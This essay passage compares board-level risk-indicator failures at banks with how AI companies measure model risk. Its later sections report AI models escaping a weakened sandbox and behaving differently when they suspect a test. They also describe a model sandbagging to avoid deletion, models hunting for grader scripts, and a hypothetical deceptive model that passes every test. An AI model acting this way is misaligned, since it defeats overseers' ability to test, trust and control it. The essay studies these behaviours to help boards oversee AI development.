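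One of the limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. In January 2012, the office's value at risk rose enough to push the whole bank over its limit, and senior executives approved a temporary increase. Before the end of the month, the office adopted a new model that roughly halved its reported risk and brought it back within limits, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

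JPMorgan's own task force later found that a formula in the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was. Banks often have good reasons to replace a model, though, and some of the people involved may have believed that the old one exaggerated the risk.

By contrast, another measure, which estimated how much the portfolio could lose in an extremely bad year, reached $6.3 billion around the end of February. A senior risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". The estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because it described an extreme outcome and was not a forecast. Still, it was of the right order of magnitude, and it was produced more than two months before the bank told shareholders that anything was wrong.

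Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, went further and changed its assumptions about two risks so that the measured risks fell, without fully dealing with the risks themselves. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review reports that the bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive a rush of withdrawals and was badly exposed to rising interest rates. The full board did not receive adequate information about either risk. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and management expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

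Directors can guard against this with fairly little effort by asking who proposed a change of method and by asking to see the old and new readings side by side for several quarters afterward. AI companies will face the issue often, because they have to replace tests that have become too easy for their models. If the invented company in the first section switched to a harder biology test, its score could drop from amber to green even though the model could help an attacker just as much as before.

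### The 230 dismissals

Wells Fargo's own staff had the important figure, and it was a simple one. Retail branch employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and the bank dismissed people for this year after year. Regulators imposed a $185 million penalty in September 2016 (6abc, *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings*, 2017), and the affair became a national scandal.

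The bank's independent directors then investigated with the help of the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, and published the results in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that the head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt, told some directors at a meeting in May 2015 that the bank had dismissed 230 people over sales practices. Carrier Management (2017) reports that members of the board's risk committee took this to be the total for the previous two years. The true number was about 2,500. JD Supra, a legal news site, gives a total of more than 5,000 dismissals and says the risk committee did not know of it until the bank settled with the regulators.

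The directors got another chance in October 2015, when Tolstedt gave them a presentation that board members later felt had "minimized and understated" the problem. Some senior executives in retail banking and risk had known since 2012 that the sales strategy was causing trouble.

The inquiry was judging people who had misled their own board, so it had a reason to stress how little the directors had been able to see. MBELR, a University of Michigan law journal, cites critics who thought the report made the board look out of touch when it had been negligent. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice, and the report does not give her side. Whether the board was out of touch or negligent, the directors had a number and did not ask what it covered. They could have asked for the bank-wide total, or for the same figure in each of the previous five years.

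Even the right number would have needed interpretation, because a high count of dismissals could mean either that misconduct was widespread or that the bank had become better at catching it. But a risk committee would have found it hard to overlook 2,500 dismissals, while 230 in a very large company could look like a few bad employees. The penalty was small compared with the losses at the other banks. Wells Fargo lost more later, when the Federal Reserve stopped it from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets.

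### Four ways for an indicator to fail

| How the indicator failed | Where it happened | What a board's dashboard could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator existed | Société Générale did not monitor the nominal size of positions or cancelled trades | Nothing |
| Staff dismissed or tolerated the warning | Alerts about Kerviel; Credit Suisse's exposure limit; JPMorgan's estimate of an extremely bad year; Silicon Valley Bank's withdrawal tests | Red, if the reading reached the board at all |
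| Someone redefined the indicator | JPMorgan's value at risk; Silicon Valley Bank's assumptions | Green, perhaps soon after red |
| The bad news disappeared in aggregation | Wells Fargo's dismissals; the deposits on Kerviel's futures | Green |

Only the first row of the table calls for a new indicator. A board that reacts to a disaster by adding indicators to its dashboard is treating the other three problems as if they were the same as the first, and the additions may make the last one worse. The table also shows a weakness in checking an indicator's colour after an incident. At JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, the measures were relevant, but the readings were green because of what people had done to them before they reached the top of the bank.

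Of the five cases, only Kerviel's fraud and the misconduct at Wells Fargo were operational losses in the strict sense, although share prices determined how much the fraud cost. JPMorgan made a market loss on positions it knew it owned, and Credit Suisse made a credit loss because a client could not pay. Silicon Valley Bank failed because of interest rate losses and a run by its depositors. Poor controls made these last three cases worse, but their losses were not the operational kind that Curti and Migueis studied.

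A bank that lends money or holds securities can usually calculate its exposure, which sets some bound on what it could lose. JPMorgan and Credit Suisse both had such a figure. Nobody has an equivalent for the theft of an AI model's weights or for loss of control over a model. An AI company's directors would be closer to the position of Société Générale's directors, with anomalies scattered across departments and no single number that grows with the danger.

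### How often do the same signals come to nothing?

These banks are in the textbooks because they lost a great deal of money. Their histories show that warnings are common before disasters, but a director who has just seen a warning needs to know how often disaster follows one. As the false-alarm calculation in the previous section showed, that depends largely on how often sound banks also exceed their limits for months. The inquiries don't establish how often this happens, though an Australian review has since found companies that were outside their risk limits for months or years without collapsing.

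Hindsight also makes the warnings look more distinct than they were. The inspectors at Société Générale searched for emails about Kerviel because they already knew he was guilty. They don't say how many alerts a typical honest trader generated. The market risk team habitually blamed the computer systems, which suggests that at least its own alerts were routine.

The same inspectors also searched the bank's trading businesses worldwide for anyone who had used Kerviel's techniques or showed similar warning signs, such as very little holiday, letters from an exchange, or unusual growth in profits. They found 315 people whose profiles needed a closer look and, after interviews and checks on their trades, concluded that none had used his methods. Counting Kerviel, the profile correctly identified one person in 316. That is only a rough guide, because the inspectors built the profile around him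 and looked only for frauds like his.

Whether an indicator is worth having depends largely on the cost of responding to a false alarm. A hit rate of one in 316 would not justify suspending a trader, but it would have justified an interview, since the €4.9 billion loss divided by 316 is about €15.5 million per person. The entire investigation, of which these checks were one part, used a team of just over forty employees, according to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), and took about four months.

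An alert can also be correct when no loss follows. Through most of 2007, Kerviel held hidden positions that reached about €30 billion, dozens of alerts went off, and he made €1.5 billion. If he had stopped at the end of December, anyone checking whether the alerts predicted losses would have counted them as false, even though they had correctly detected that the bank was taking an enormous risk.

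Comparing firms that faced the same danger, whether or not they had large losses, would give better evidence. The bank data in the previous section do this for operational losses, since Curti and Migueis did not pick their 38 banks for having had disasters. Archegos allows a small comparison for credit losses, because several banks had it as a client when it defaulted. Nomura lost nearly $3 billion, a little over half as much as Credit Suisse, and BNN Bloomberg says that the Wall Street banks lost far less. How the banks responded to their indicators may explain part of that gap, but so may how much business they did with Archegos and how quickly they sold its shares.

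Cases in which an indicator led to action in time are harder to find, because losses that were prevented do not lead to inquiries. Société Générale was nearly such a case. In November 2007, its brokerage subsidiary Fimat opened an investigation into rapid revenue growth at a desk that Kerviel used. The investigators suggested contacting the parent bank about the volume of orders, but Fimat's management thought this premature, and the investigation was still unfinished when the fraud came to light. Kerviel was closing his index positions that November and had none left by 31 December. Contacting the bank in November could have exposed him while it still had a €1.5 billion profit on his trades.

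*Risk Mismanagement* (2009), an article by Joe Nocera in The New York Times Magazine, describes how Goldman Sachs did act in time. In December 2006, the bank's mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. The amounts were small, but the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called about fifteen people together to discuss them, and they decided to cut the bank's exposure to mortgage securities. The market collapsed the following year. The indicator was simply daily profit and loss, and it worked because executives with the power to sell looked at it every day. A quarterly report to the board would probably have arrived too late. This story also comes from a biased sample. It is famous because house prices went on to fall, and a bank that sold after ten bad days and then missed a recovery would not have received the same attention.

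## How did bank boards respond when indicators were outside their limits?

Boards often let indicators stay outside their limits. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, examined seven large financial companies and found several that had exceeded their boards' limits for months or years. None of the seven had collapsed, so their records show how companies treat these indicators when there has been no disaster to draw attention to them.

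ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report*, published in October 2019, covers Australia's four largest banks, the insurer IAG and the wealth managers AMP and IOOF. The report came soon after a public inquiry, the Financial Services Royal Commission, exposed serious misconduct in the industry. ASIC used its legal powers to obtain more than 29,000 documents and held 60 voluntary interviews with directors and executives. The report concentrates on compliance risk (breaking laws or rules), which is one part of non-financial risk, along with operational risk and conduct risk (unethical behaviour by staff or managers).

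### Red for thirty months

At one of the companies, all three financial risks stayed within the board's limits throughout 2017 and 2018. Over the same period, two of the three non-financial risks were outside appetite, meaning past the limit the board had approved, and the third was close to its limit. The board's risk committee discussed particular problems as they came up, but ASIC saw no clear evidence in the minutes that the committee had pressed management to bring these risks back within their limits for good.

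At another company, 62% of the non-financial metrics were outside or approaching their limits in September 2018, compared with 6% of the financial metrics. One non-financial risk had been outside its limit for 30 consecutive months, and another had moved in and out of its limit over a similar period.

ASIC describes this as tacit acceptance. These boards never voted to take more risk than their written statements allowed, but they let the readings stay outside the limits, so in practice their risk appetite was higher than the one they had approved. As at Credit Suisse, this also stops the indicator from working as a warning, because directors learn nothing new from a 31st red reading in a row, even if the danger has just doubled.

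Part of the contrast with financial risk may come from how long repairs take. A bank that holds too many bonds can usually sell some within days, but fixing a weak compliance system can take years, and several companies said they could not find people with the right expertise. Part of it also comes from the limits, because some boards had declared that the company must comply fully with every law, a standard a very large bank is unlikely ever to meet. An indicator that is always red may then mean only that the limit was unrealistic. An AI company would have the same problem if its board declared zero tolerance for unauthorised actions by agents while its engineers logged several a week.

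ASIC wanted boards to demand that risk return quickly to within the stated appetite, and otherwise to consider stopping the activity that caused the breach. It also allowed for reviewing the appetite itself. Such a review could lead a board to raise a limit, as JPMorgan's managers did, but a full board that does this openly and records why at least knows what it has agreed to.

### What the limits measured

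Six of the seven companies had a stated appetite for compliance risk and metrics for it. The seventh had marked the item "not applicable" and relied on its subsidiaries' statements. Only two companies had metrics that showed when they were approaching a limit. At the other four, the metrics could show directors that the company had exceeded a limit but gave no earlier warning that would let them prevent it.

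Most of the metrics were lagging indicators, such as the number of legal breaches. ASIC found a few leading indicators, such as the number of audit issues reopened after being declared fixed too soon. It thought these were an improvement but could not yet reliably show that a company was nearing its limit.

Companies measured financial risks in much more detail than non-financial ones. One company tracked its financial risks with 88 metrics, split by country, product and subsidiary, and its non-financial risks with 14, mostly totals for the whole group. Some boards had set a limit of zero tolerance for deliberate or negligent breaches, but their metrics largely recorded the type of breach, not whether it was deliberate.

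At two companies, ASIC met board members who could not explain the compliance risk metrics or understood them inconsistently. At one company, the chief risk officer doubted the accuracy of a compliance metric and suggested it was about to be dropped. The chair of the board's risk committee, interviewed separately, defended the metric and indicated there were no plans to drop it. Directors who are unsure what a metric measures will struggle to ask the kind of question that could have shown that Wells Fargo's figure of 230 dismissals was misleading.

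### Half a minute per page

Directors had to find the indicators in long sets of meeting papers. The papers for a risk committee meeting averaged 293 pages across the six companies for which ASIC gives figures, ranging from 137 to 703 pages. They consisted of 10 to 43 documents on average. One chair said that directors had recently received 900 pages for a round of board and committee meetings, and that 130 would have been enough.

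The committees met between four and twelve times a year, for a total of roughly 10 to 37 hours. A committee that sat for 20 hours over eight meetings would have two and a half hours for a 293-page pack, or about half a minute per page. Directors read the papers beforehand, but they could discuss little of a pack in the meeting itself. Committees that met about once a month covered a wider range of new matters, while those that met less often tended to repeat the same agenda.

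The order of material in board papers could also hide bad news. One chief risk officer's report mostly covered the risks rated green before those past their limits. Other reports put important facts about non-financial risk in appendices. ASIC wondered whether some board packs were written to inform directors or to save their writers from deciding what to leave out. It did not think a page limit would solve the problem, because companies were already ignoring their own length guidelines.

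Companies often escalated urgent matters in other ways. Between meetings, a chief risk officer might call the committee's chair, who sometimes phoned or emailed the other members. At other companies, the chief executive spoke to the chair of the board, or the matter waited for the next monthly board meeting. One company had a written procedure for urgent matters but didn't always follow it. ASIC warned that improvised escalation could leave some directors out of a decision and let the follow-up lapse.

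The most candid discussions were also the least documented. At six of the seven companies, the risk committee held closed sessions without most or all managers. Directors valued these sessions highly because they could discuss sensitive matters freely. Two companies took minutes of them, two took partial minutes, and two took none, so an absent director had to rely on what a colleague remembered to pass on.

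Some boards tried to avoid these gaps by having all directors attend the risk committee. The full board routinely attended at one of the seven companies in 2016 and at six by 2019. Supporters said this kept information from being lost between the committee and the board. Others complained that the larger audience stifled discussion and encouraged managers to bring good news.

### How often directors pushed back

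ASIC searched the 2018 minutes of risk committees for signs of active oversight. It counted questions and requests for more information, as well as stronger actions such as changing or rejecting a proposal. It found such signs in 29% of the items that needed a decision and 32% of those that did not. Committees were more likely to demand further work or changes on items that needed a decision, and mostly asked questions or requested information on the others.

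At one meeting, a company's managers asked the board to approve three actions after the fact, because they had not sought approval when they should have. According to the minutes, the board "expressed concern" each time and then approved all three. Three such failures suggested a fault in the company's controls, but the executives who held the delegated powers seem to have decided how far the internal review would go.

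Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach measured challenge more directly and found that outright disagreement was even rarer. They studied a year of minutes from each of nine companies controlled by the Israeli government, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009, according to *What Do Boards Really Do?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Their paper, also titled *What do Boards Really Do?*, reports that the boards disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of the issues they discussed, asked for further information or an update on 8%, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. Management gave them only one option in 99% of cases.

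The same boards look much more active if one counts meetings instead of issues. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted differently from the chief executive. A meeting covers several issues, so even occasional challenges can affect many meetings. Low rates of disagreement also don't prove that directors are passive, because a manager who expects objections may fix a proposal before the board sees it. But neither the per-issue nor the per-meeting figures can show whether directors would intervene on the one item that could cause a rare catastrophe, which is what matters here.

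### Good results at Commonwealth Bank

The best account of why a board might tolerate indicators outside their limits comes from an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, one of ASIC's seven companies. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced the inquiry in August 2017 after incidents that, according to APRA (2018), had damaged the bank's reputation. In one of them, the financial crime agency AUSTRAC had taken the bank to court over breaches of anti-money-laundering laws.

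Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, conclude that continued financial success "dulled the senses of the institution". The bank ranked first on many financial measures, and since July 2015 it had led the major banks in a customer satisfaction survey. Its directors saw the satisfaction scores but received no figures on complaints. An interviewee told the panel that people at the bank assumed its controls were satisfactory because losses had been low. A few years without a disaster are very weak evidence about rare disasters, as the earlier arithmetic on clean records showed.

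The bank's internal auditors gave its controls against money laundering their worst rating, Red, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In the second report, they noted that an issue from the first had made no progress because nobody was responsible for it. Members of the board's audit committee relied on summaries and did not routinely receive the Red reports or ask for them. When the committee discussed the second report in August 2015, it did not formally ask the risk committee to reconsider how much risk the bank was running. The risk committee's papers did not reflect the seriousness of the problem until November 2016, when the risk department ranked it as the bank's top operational risk.

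The bank's indicators were poorly designed to show whether its controls were working. Until August 2017, two of the five operational and compliance metrics in its appetite statement measured how promptly staff recorded incidents or reported breaches to regulators, so a bank could score well on both while its controls were failing. The replacements were better, but they still combined very different risks. In December 2017, almost 12% of the key controls over the bank's most serious risks had poor ratings, just above the 10% that was supposed to trigger a response. For both security and resilience risks, the share was above the bank's outer limit of 20%.

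The bank also let deadlines for fixing problems slip. By October 2017, it had postponed the repair date at least twice for more than a quarter of the serious open issues from badly rated audits. The average time to resolve serious issues had risen from 200 to 275 days in about three years. In one case, managers knew of gaps in a unit's controls in December 2011 but began a project to fix them only in 2013, after APRA intervened. They ended the project in January 2015 despite a warning from the auditors, resumed it only after a Red report that October, and finished in March 2018. iTnews' *CBA told to give IT more executive influence* adds that the bank had acknowledged in late 2016 that it was outside its appetite for IT risk. External auditors had found weak controls over access to its computer systems as early as 2012, and the bank had still not fully fixed them by the time of the inquiry.

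Personal respect also made directors less willing to question what they heard. The previous chair of the risk committee and the chief risk officer were so respected as experts, and worked together so closely, that others felt the real discussion had taken place before the meeting. Their expertise was mainly in financial risk. Less senior staff were less sure it was safe to report problems. In the inquiry's staff survey, about 95% of executive general managers but only 68% of middle managers were confident that the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct confidentially.

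Laker and colleagues had access to board papers, minutes and interviews, so their account of what the committees did is strong. Their explanation is less certain because they did not compare the bank with a less successful one, where complacency, deference and poor metrics might have caused the same delays. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) reports that the regulator, APRA, responded by requiring the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital.

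### How far the findings reach

Lawyers who advise boards quickly pointed out the limits of ASIC's review. Bednall notes in *ASIC's Governance Foray* that it left out other large financial companies, such as Macquarie and QBE, and every company outside finance. Conventus Law (2019) remarks that ASIC applied findings from "just seven" firms to all listed companies, and that the findings contained no surprises. Gilbert + Tobin called the findings "hardly ground-breaking" and raised the fear that regulatory over-reach was making it too risky to be a director.

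The sample of seven companies is too small to show how common these problems are across an economy, and the companies were unusual. ASIC chose them because it expected large firms to have mature procedures, but it studied them during and just after a scandal. Its detailed figures on breaches come from only two of them. To protect the companies' identities, ASIC also labelled them with new random letters in each chart, so readers can't check whether the companies with the longest papers or shortest meetings were also the slowest to correct breaches.

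Halstead and Giordano (2019), in *A call to action on non-financial risk*, ask how far the findings apply to risks the review did not examine. Compliance breaches in a big bank are frequent and mostly small, which makes them a poor model for a catastrophe. But ASIC saw indicators stay outside their limits for long periods across non-financial risks generally, and boards' habit of tolerating this doesn't obviously depend on what the indicator measures. The habit could even be stronger for a catastrophic risk, since boards may go years without a loss and forget why the limit exists.

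Minutes are the weakest part of the evidence. ASIC admits that most were brief and formulaic, and much of the frankest discussion took place in closed sessions, at dinners or in private conversations. The 29% figure therefore probably understates how often directors asked questions. But the figures on risks outside appetite don't depend on the minutes, and one risk stayed outside its limit for 30 months despite any objections directors raised in private.

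A more serious problem is that ASIC did not test whether companies with more demanding boards harmed fewer customers. The compensation bills it cites, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars, are for the industry as a whole. Its case for active oversight rests on directors' duties and on the plausible view that unattended problems get worse.

### What the better boards did

Most of the practices ASIC praised were simple. One company set an amber level at which directors had to discuss the risk and a red level at which managers had to act. Another made the executive responsible for a red incident attend the board meeting and take charge of resolving it. A third listed risks in its compliance report from most to least severe, after its directors insisted. The company that came closest to enforcing a limit said it would change how it provided certain products and services if it expected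 to be outside its risk appetite for a long time.

Laker and colleagues describe similar practices at other banks. Managers responsible for a Red audit issue explain it to the audit committee in person, and in many cases the committee must review any request for more time. Some risk committees in Europe and the United States meet the specialists who deal with money laundering or cyberattacks, so directors hear accounts that senior managers have not edited. These practices make delay embarrassing for the person responsible, and they require no new indicators.

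### Whether boards improved

Commonwealth Bank appears to have improved. APRA reduced the bank's capital penalty in November 2020, and Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that it had completed its repair plan. Promontory, a consultancy that had monitored the repairs, found in its *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) that the bank had sustained the results in all 15 areas examined. This finding calls for some caution because the bank commissioned the review and supplied the information for it. Promontory also warned that challenge can weaken when a bank is doing well, and that Commonwealth Bank's strong profits made continued board scrutiny essential.

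ANZ, another of the seven, did worse. APRA raised its extra capital requirement from A$500 million to A$750 million in August 2024, and later to A$1 billion, according to Capital Brief. ANZ made a court-enforceable promise to reform in April 2025, according to Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026). ANZ's *Root Cause Analysis Summary* (2025) lists reluctance to challenge and to deliver bad news among the causes of its problems. Risk reports often gave a positive picture "despite obvious" difficulties and did not sufficiently escalate critical issues. ANZ expected its repairs to take three to four years. Neither bank's summary gives the number of months any risk spent outside appetite, so the summaries do not directly update the 2019 figures.

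The same problem occurred outside banking at ASX, which runs Australia's main stock exchange and was not in the 2019 sample. In April 2026 ASIC said that immature risk management had left the company "overly reactive and tactical" in dealing with incidents. *Inquiry into ASX Group* (Whitfield, Holman and Debelle, 2026) found that ASX's boards and executives had underestimated how much needed to change, even with repairs under way. They had plenty of information, because ASX had been the subject of more than 120 reports on its governance, capability, culture and risk management since January 2020. The panel thought the company was overwhelmed and deliberately did not add another long list of recommendations.

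## What can an AI company measure, and how far can the results be trusted?

An AI company can test a model for dangerous behaviour before anyone outside the company has used it. Banks have no real equivalent, because they can't simulate thousands of years of a trader's work and count the frauds. An AI company's directors could therefore get earlier warnings than any of the bank directors described so far. How far they can trust those warnings depends on the steps that link a test result to a catastrophe, and every measurement now available relies on an assumption about at least one of those steps.

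### Five kinds of indicator

| Indicator | What it stands in for | What a board has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities | How much the model could help an attacker, or do by itself | Success on test tasks carries over to a real attack, and the testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Rate of misbehaviour in tests | How often the model would exceed its instructions in real use | The model behaves the same way outside tests, and minor misbehaviour shares causes with the catastrophic kind |
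| Safeguard failure rate | An attacker's chance of getting past the filters | Real attackers resemble the testers and are no more persistent |
| Security findings | How hard it would be to steal the model's weights | The weaknesses that staff have found are a fair guide to those they have not |
| Use of AI inside the company | How far the company's own research depends on work that people cannot fully check | People would notice the dependence becoming dangerous while they could still reverse it |

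A capability score describes the model, but the risk also depends on the model's safeguards and who can use it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. A single biology score would cover both products, even though they pose different risks to the public.

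A low misbehaviour rate can still mean many incidents if a model is heavily used. Anthropic reported finding unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model) for the earlier Mythos 5.1. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 million completions would include 10,000 with unwanted actions. The actions Anthropic found were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own.

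Safeguard tests can mislead in a similar way, because an attacker can try again. If a filter stops 99% of messages and each message is an independent attempt, someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter stops 99.9%, the chance is still about 10%. The filter row on the invented dashboard counted a whole attack as one attempt. A company that filled in that row from tests of single messages would make its safeguards look far stronger than they are, unless it also caught persistent users.

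Security findings, like Wells Fargo's count of dismissals, may rise simply because staff have started looking harder. A low count can result from a poor search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 test transcripts missed one of four serious incidents.

The company's own use of AI is the hardest of the five to turn into a limit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a separate METR estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and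 perhaps as much as 3 times. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for this risk, and Mowshowitz disagrees. The estimate can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how much faster research could get before people were unable to check the work.

### What companies have promised to measure

AI companies publish policies called safety frameworks, which set out their thresholds, the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from the scheme of Campos and colleagues, so a score measures how closely a company's published promises match that scheme. For each company and criterion, one researcher looked for relevant passages and gave a score from 0% (no mention) to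 100% (exemplary). Two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice found on every criterion would have scored 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis, the part that covers KRIs and KCIs and the lowest of the four. Companies could improve their governance by adopting each other's practices, but those practices would help less with thresholds.

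Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their KRI thresholds. Most promised to act if a model gave an attacker "meaningful uplift", without defining how much help is meaningful. OpenAI, however, did set a numerical threshold for one risk, AI that improves itself. The threshold was a full model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months.

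Companies set even fewer numerical thresholds for their controls. No company scored above 10% for measurable limits on its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the safeguards) must succeed less than 1% of the time. The invented dashboard's 95% threshold for filters is more specific than anything the assessors found. Google DeepMind did better on theft because it tied its capability levels to security grades drawn up by the research organisation RAND. For loss of control, eight of the 12 companies had no control threshold. None showed in advance that its thresholds would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

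These scores don't prove that the companies measure so little in practice. The assessors read only the frameworks, and a company may keep its numbers private. They also gave credit for making a commitment, whether or not it was a good one. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores also describe policies that companies have since changed. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the assessment. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further revisions to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A director comparing two readings from that year would first have to check that the same threshold applied to both.

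### From 39% to 3.1%

For a result published in November 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to keep an agent away from everything outside it, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives a rate of 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the decline. A board would hope to see such a decline, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

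The fall from 39 escapes to three is almost certainly not due to chance, even with only 100 scenarios per model. The high starting figure is also believable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

A director can therefore conclude that the newer model breaks out far less often in tests of this kind, but not that the risk of losing control of it has fallen by a factor of twelve. The rate counts an escape that reaches a stray file the same as one that reaches a password to the store of model weights, so the remaining 3.1% could include the worst cases. That rate is also 310 runs in 10,000, far into the red on the invented dashboard, although a sandbox with a deliberate hole should produce more escapes than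 ordinary work does.

The fall may be partly due to Mythos 5.2 suspecting that it is being tested. Suppose it holds back in a share s of scenarios for that reason, and breaks out at a rate r in the rest. The measured rate is then (1 − s) × r. If r were still 39%, s would have to be 92% to explain the whole fall.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a figure from Anthropic that gives some idea of s. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic examined transcripts from a different set of tests. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. If s were 43% in the sandbox test, r would be 5.4%, and nearly all of the improvement would be genuine. At 80%, r would be 15.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 provides another clue, because it broke out in 3.3% of scenarios with a lower awareness figure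 of 36%. Suspicion is therefore probably not the main cause of the low rates, but figures from one set of tests may not apply to another.

Cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but little about how it changes behaviour, or even in which direction. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that in other models, removing awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. For the sandbox test, a board could ask for the escape rate after researchers have suppressed the model's awareness. Apollo Research (2026) notes that testing of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, included such experiments, and argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to run their own.

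How often a model discloses that it suspects a test is a poor guide to how often it recognizes one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A board that tracked only disclosures would have concluded that test awareness was falling when it was rising. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5.2 may voice more suspicion partly because it discloses its suspicions more readily. Considering the possibility of a test does not mean acting on it, but directors can no longer assume that the model rarely recognizes tests.

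In the worst case, which Apollo Research describes, a model capable of deception recognises its tests, appears harmless in all of them and acts differently after release. A risk dashboard would show that model as safer than an honest one that makes mistakes.

### What the tests fail to draw out

A capability score measures what testers managed to get a model to do, and a determined attacker may get it to do more. If the test is too easy for the model, the score gives only a lower bound on its abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper bound without writing harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several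 weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

Attackers can also improve a model by giving it better tools or training it further. In the SaferAI assessment, seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for explaining how their tests account for such improvements.

A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Cheating, such as finding the answer key, makes a model look more skilled than it is. UK AISI monitors its capability tests for cheating and treats the rates it detects as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cases. Directors therefore need to know whether anyone read the transcripts behind a score.

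### When the number becomes the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. The problem is unusually serious here because developers can train a model on what they measure. If engineers respond to a 39% escape rate by training the next model on similar scenarios, it might learn to respect boundaries or only to recognise this particular test, and either would lower the score.

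A company can check whether a model has improved generally or only learned to pass particular tests by keeping some tests away from the people who train it. If the failure rate falls from 39% to 3% on the familiar scenarios but only to 30% on the hidden ones, the model has mostly learned to pass the familiar tests. The company needs to replace the hidden tests from time to time, because even a pass or fail result can help engineers tune the model to them.

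Models can also pursue a high score. Hobbhahn reports that some models search for the scripts that will grade them, such as "grader.py", and reason about what the grader will reward. He puts test awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring behaviour. This training also encourages a model to learn how it is scored, so the pursuit of targets may be increasing test awareness.

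Companies can also change the limit. SaferAI researchers note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that the final version in August 2025 dropped them, and that the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, as JPMorgan may have had for changing its value at risk model, but it left no capability threshold that would turn an indicator red. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks allowed a subtler change by letting each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Standards could therefore fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

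### Gains between one test and the next

An amber zone gives warning only if a reading falls within it. Suppose four successive models score 12%, 20%, 28% and 55% on the invented dashboard's biology test. Amber starts at 30%, so the board sees three green readings and then a red one. Management was supposed to prepare stronger filters at amber, but no reading triggers that step.

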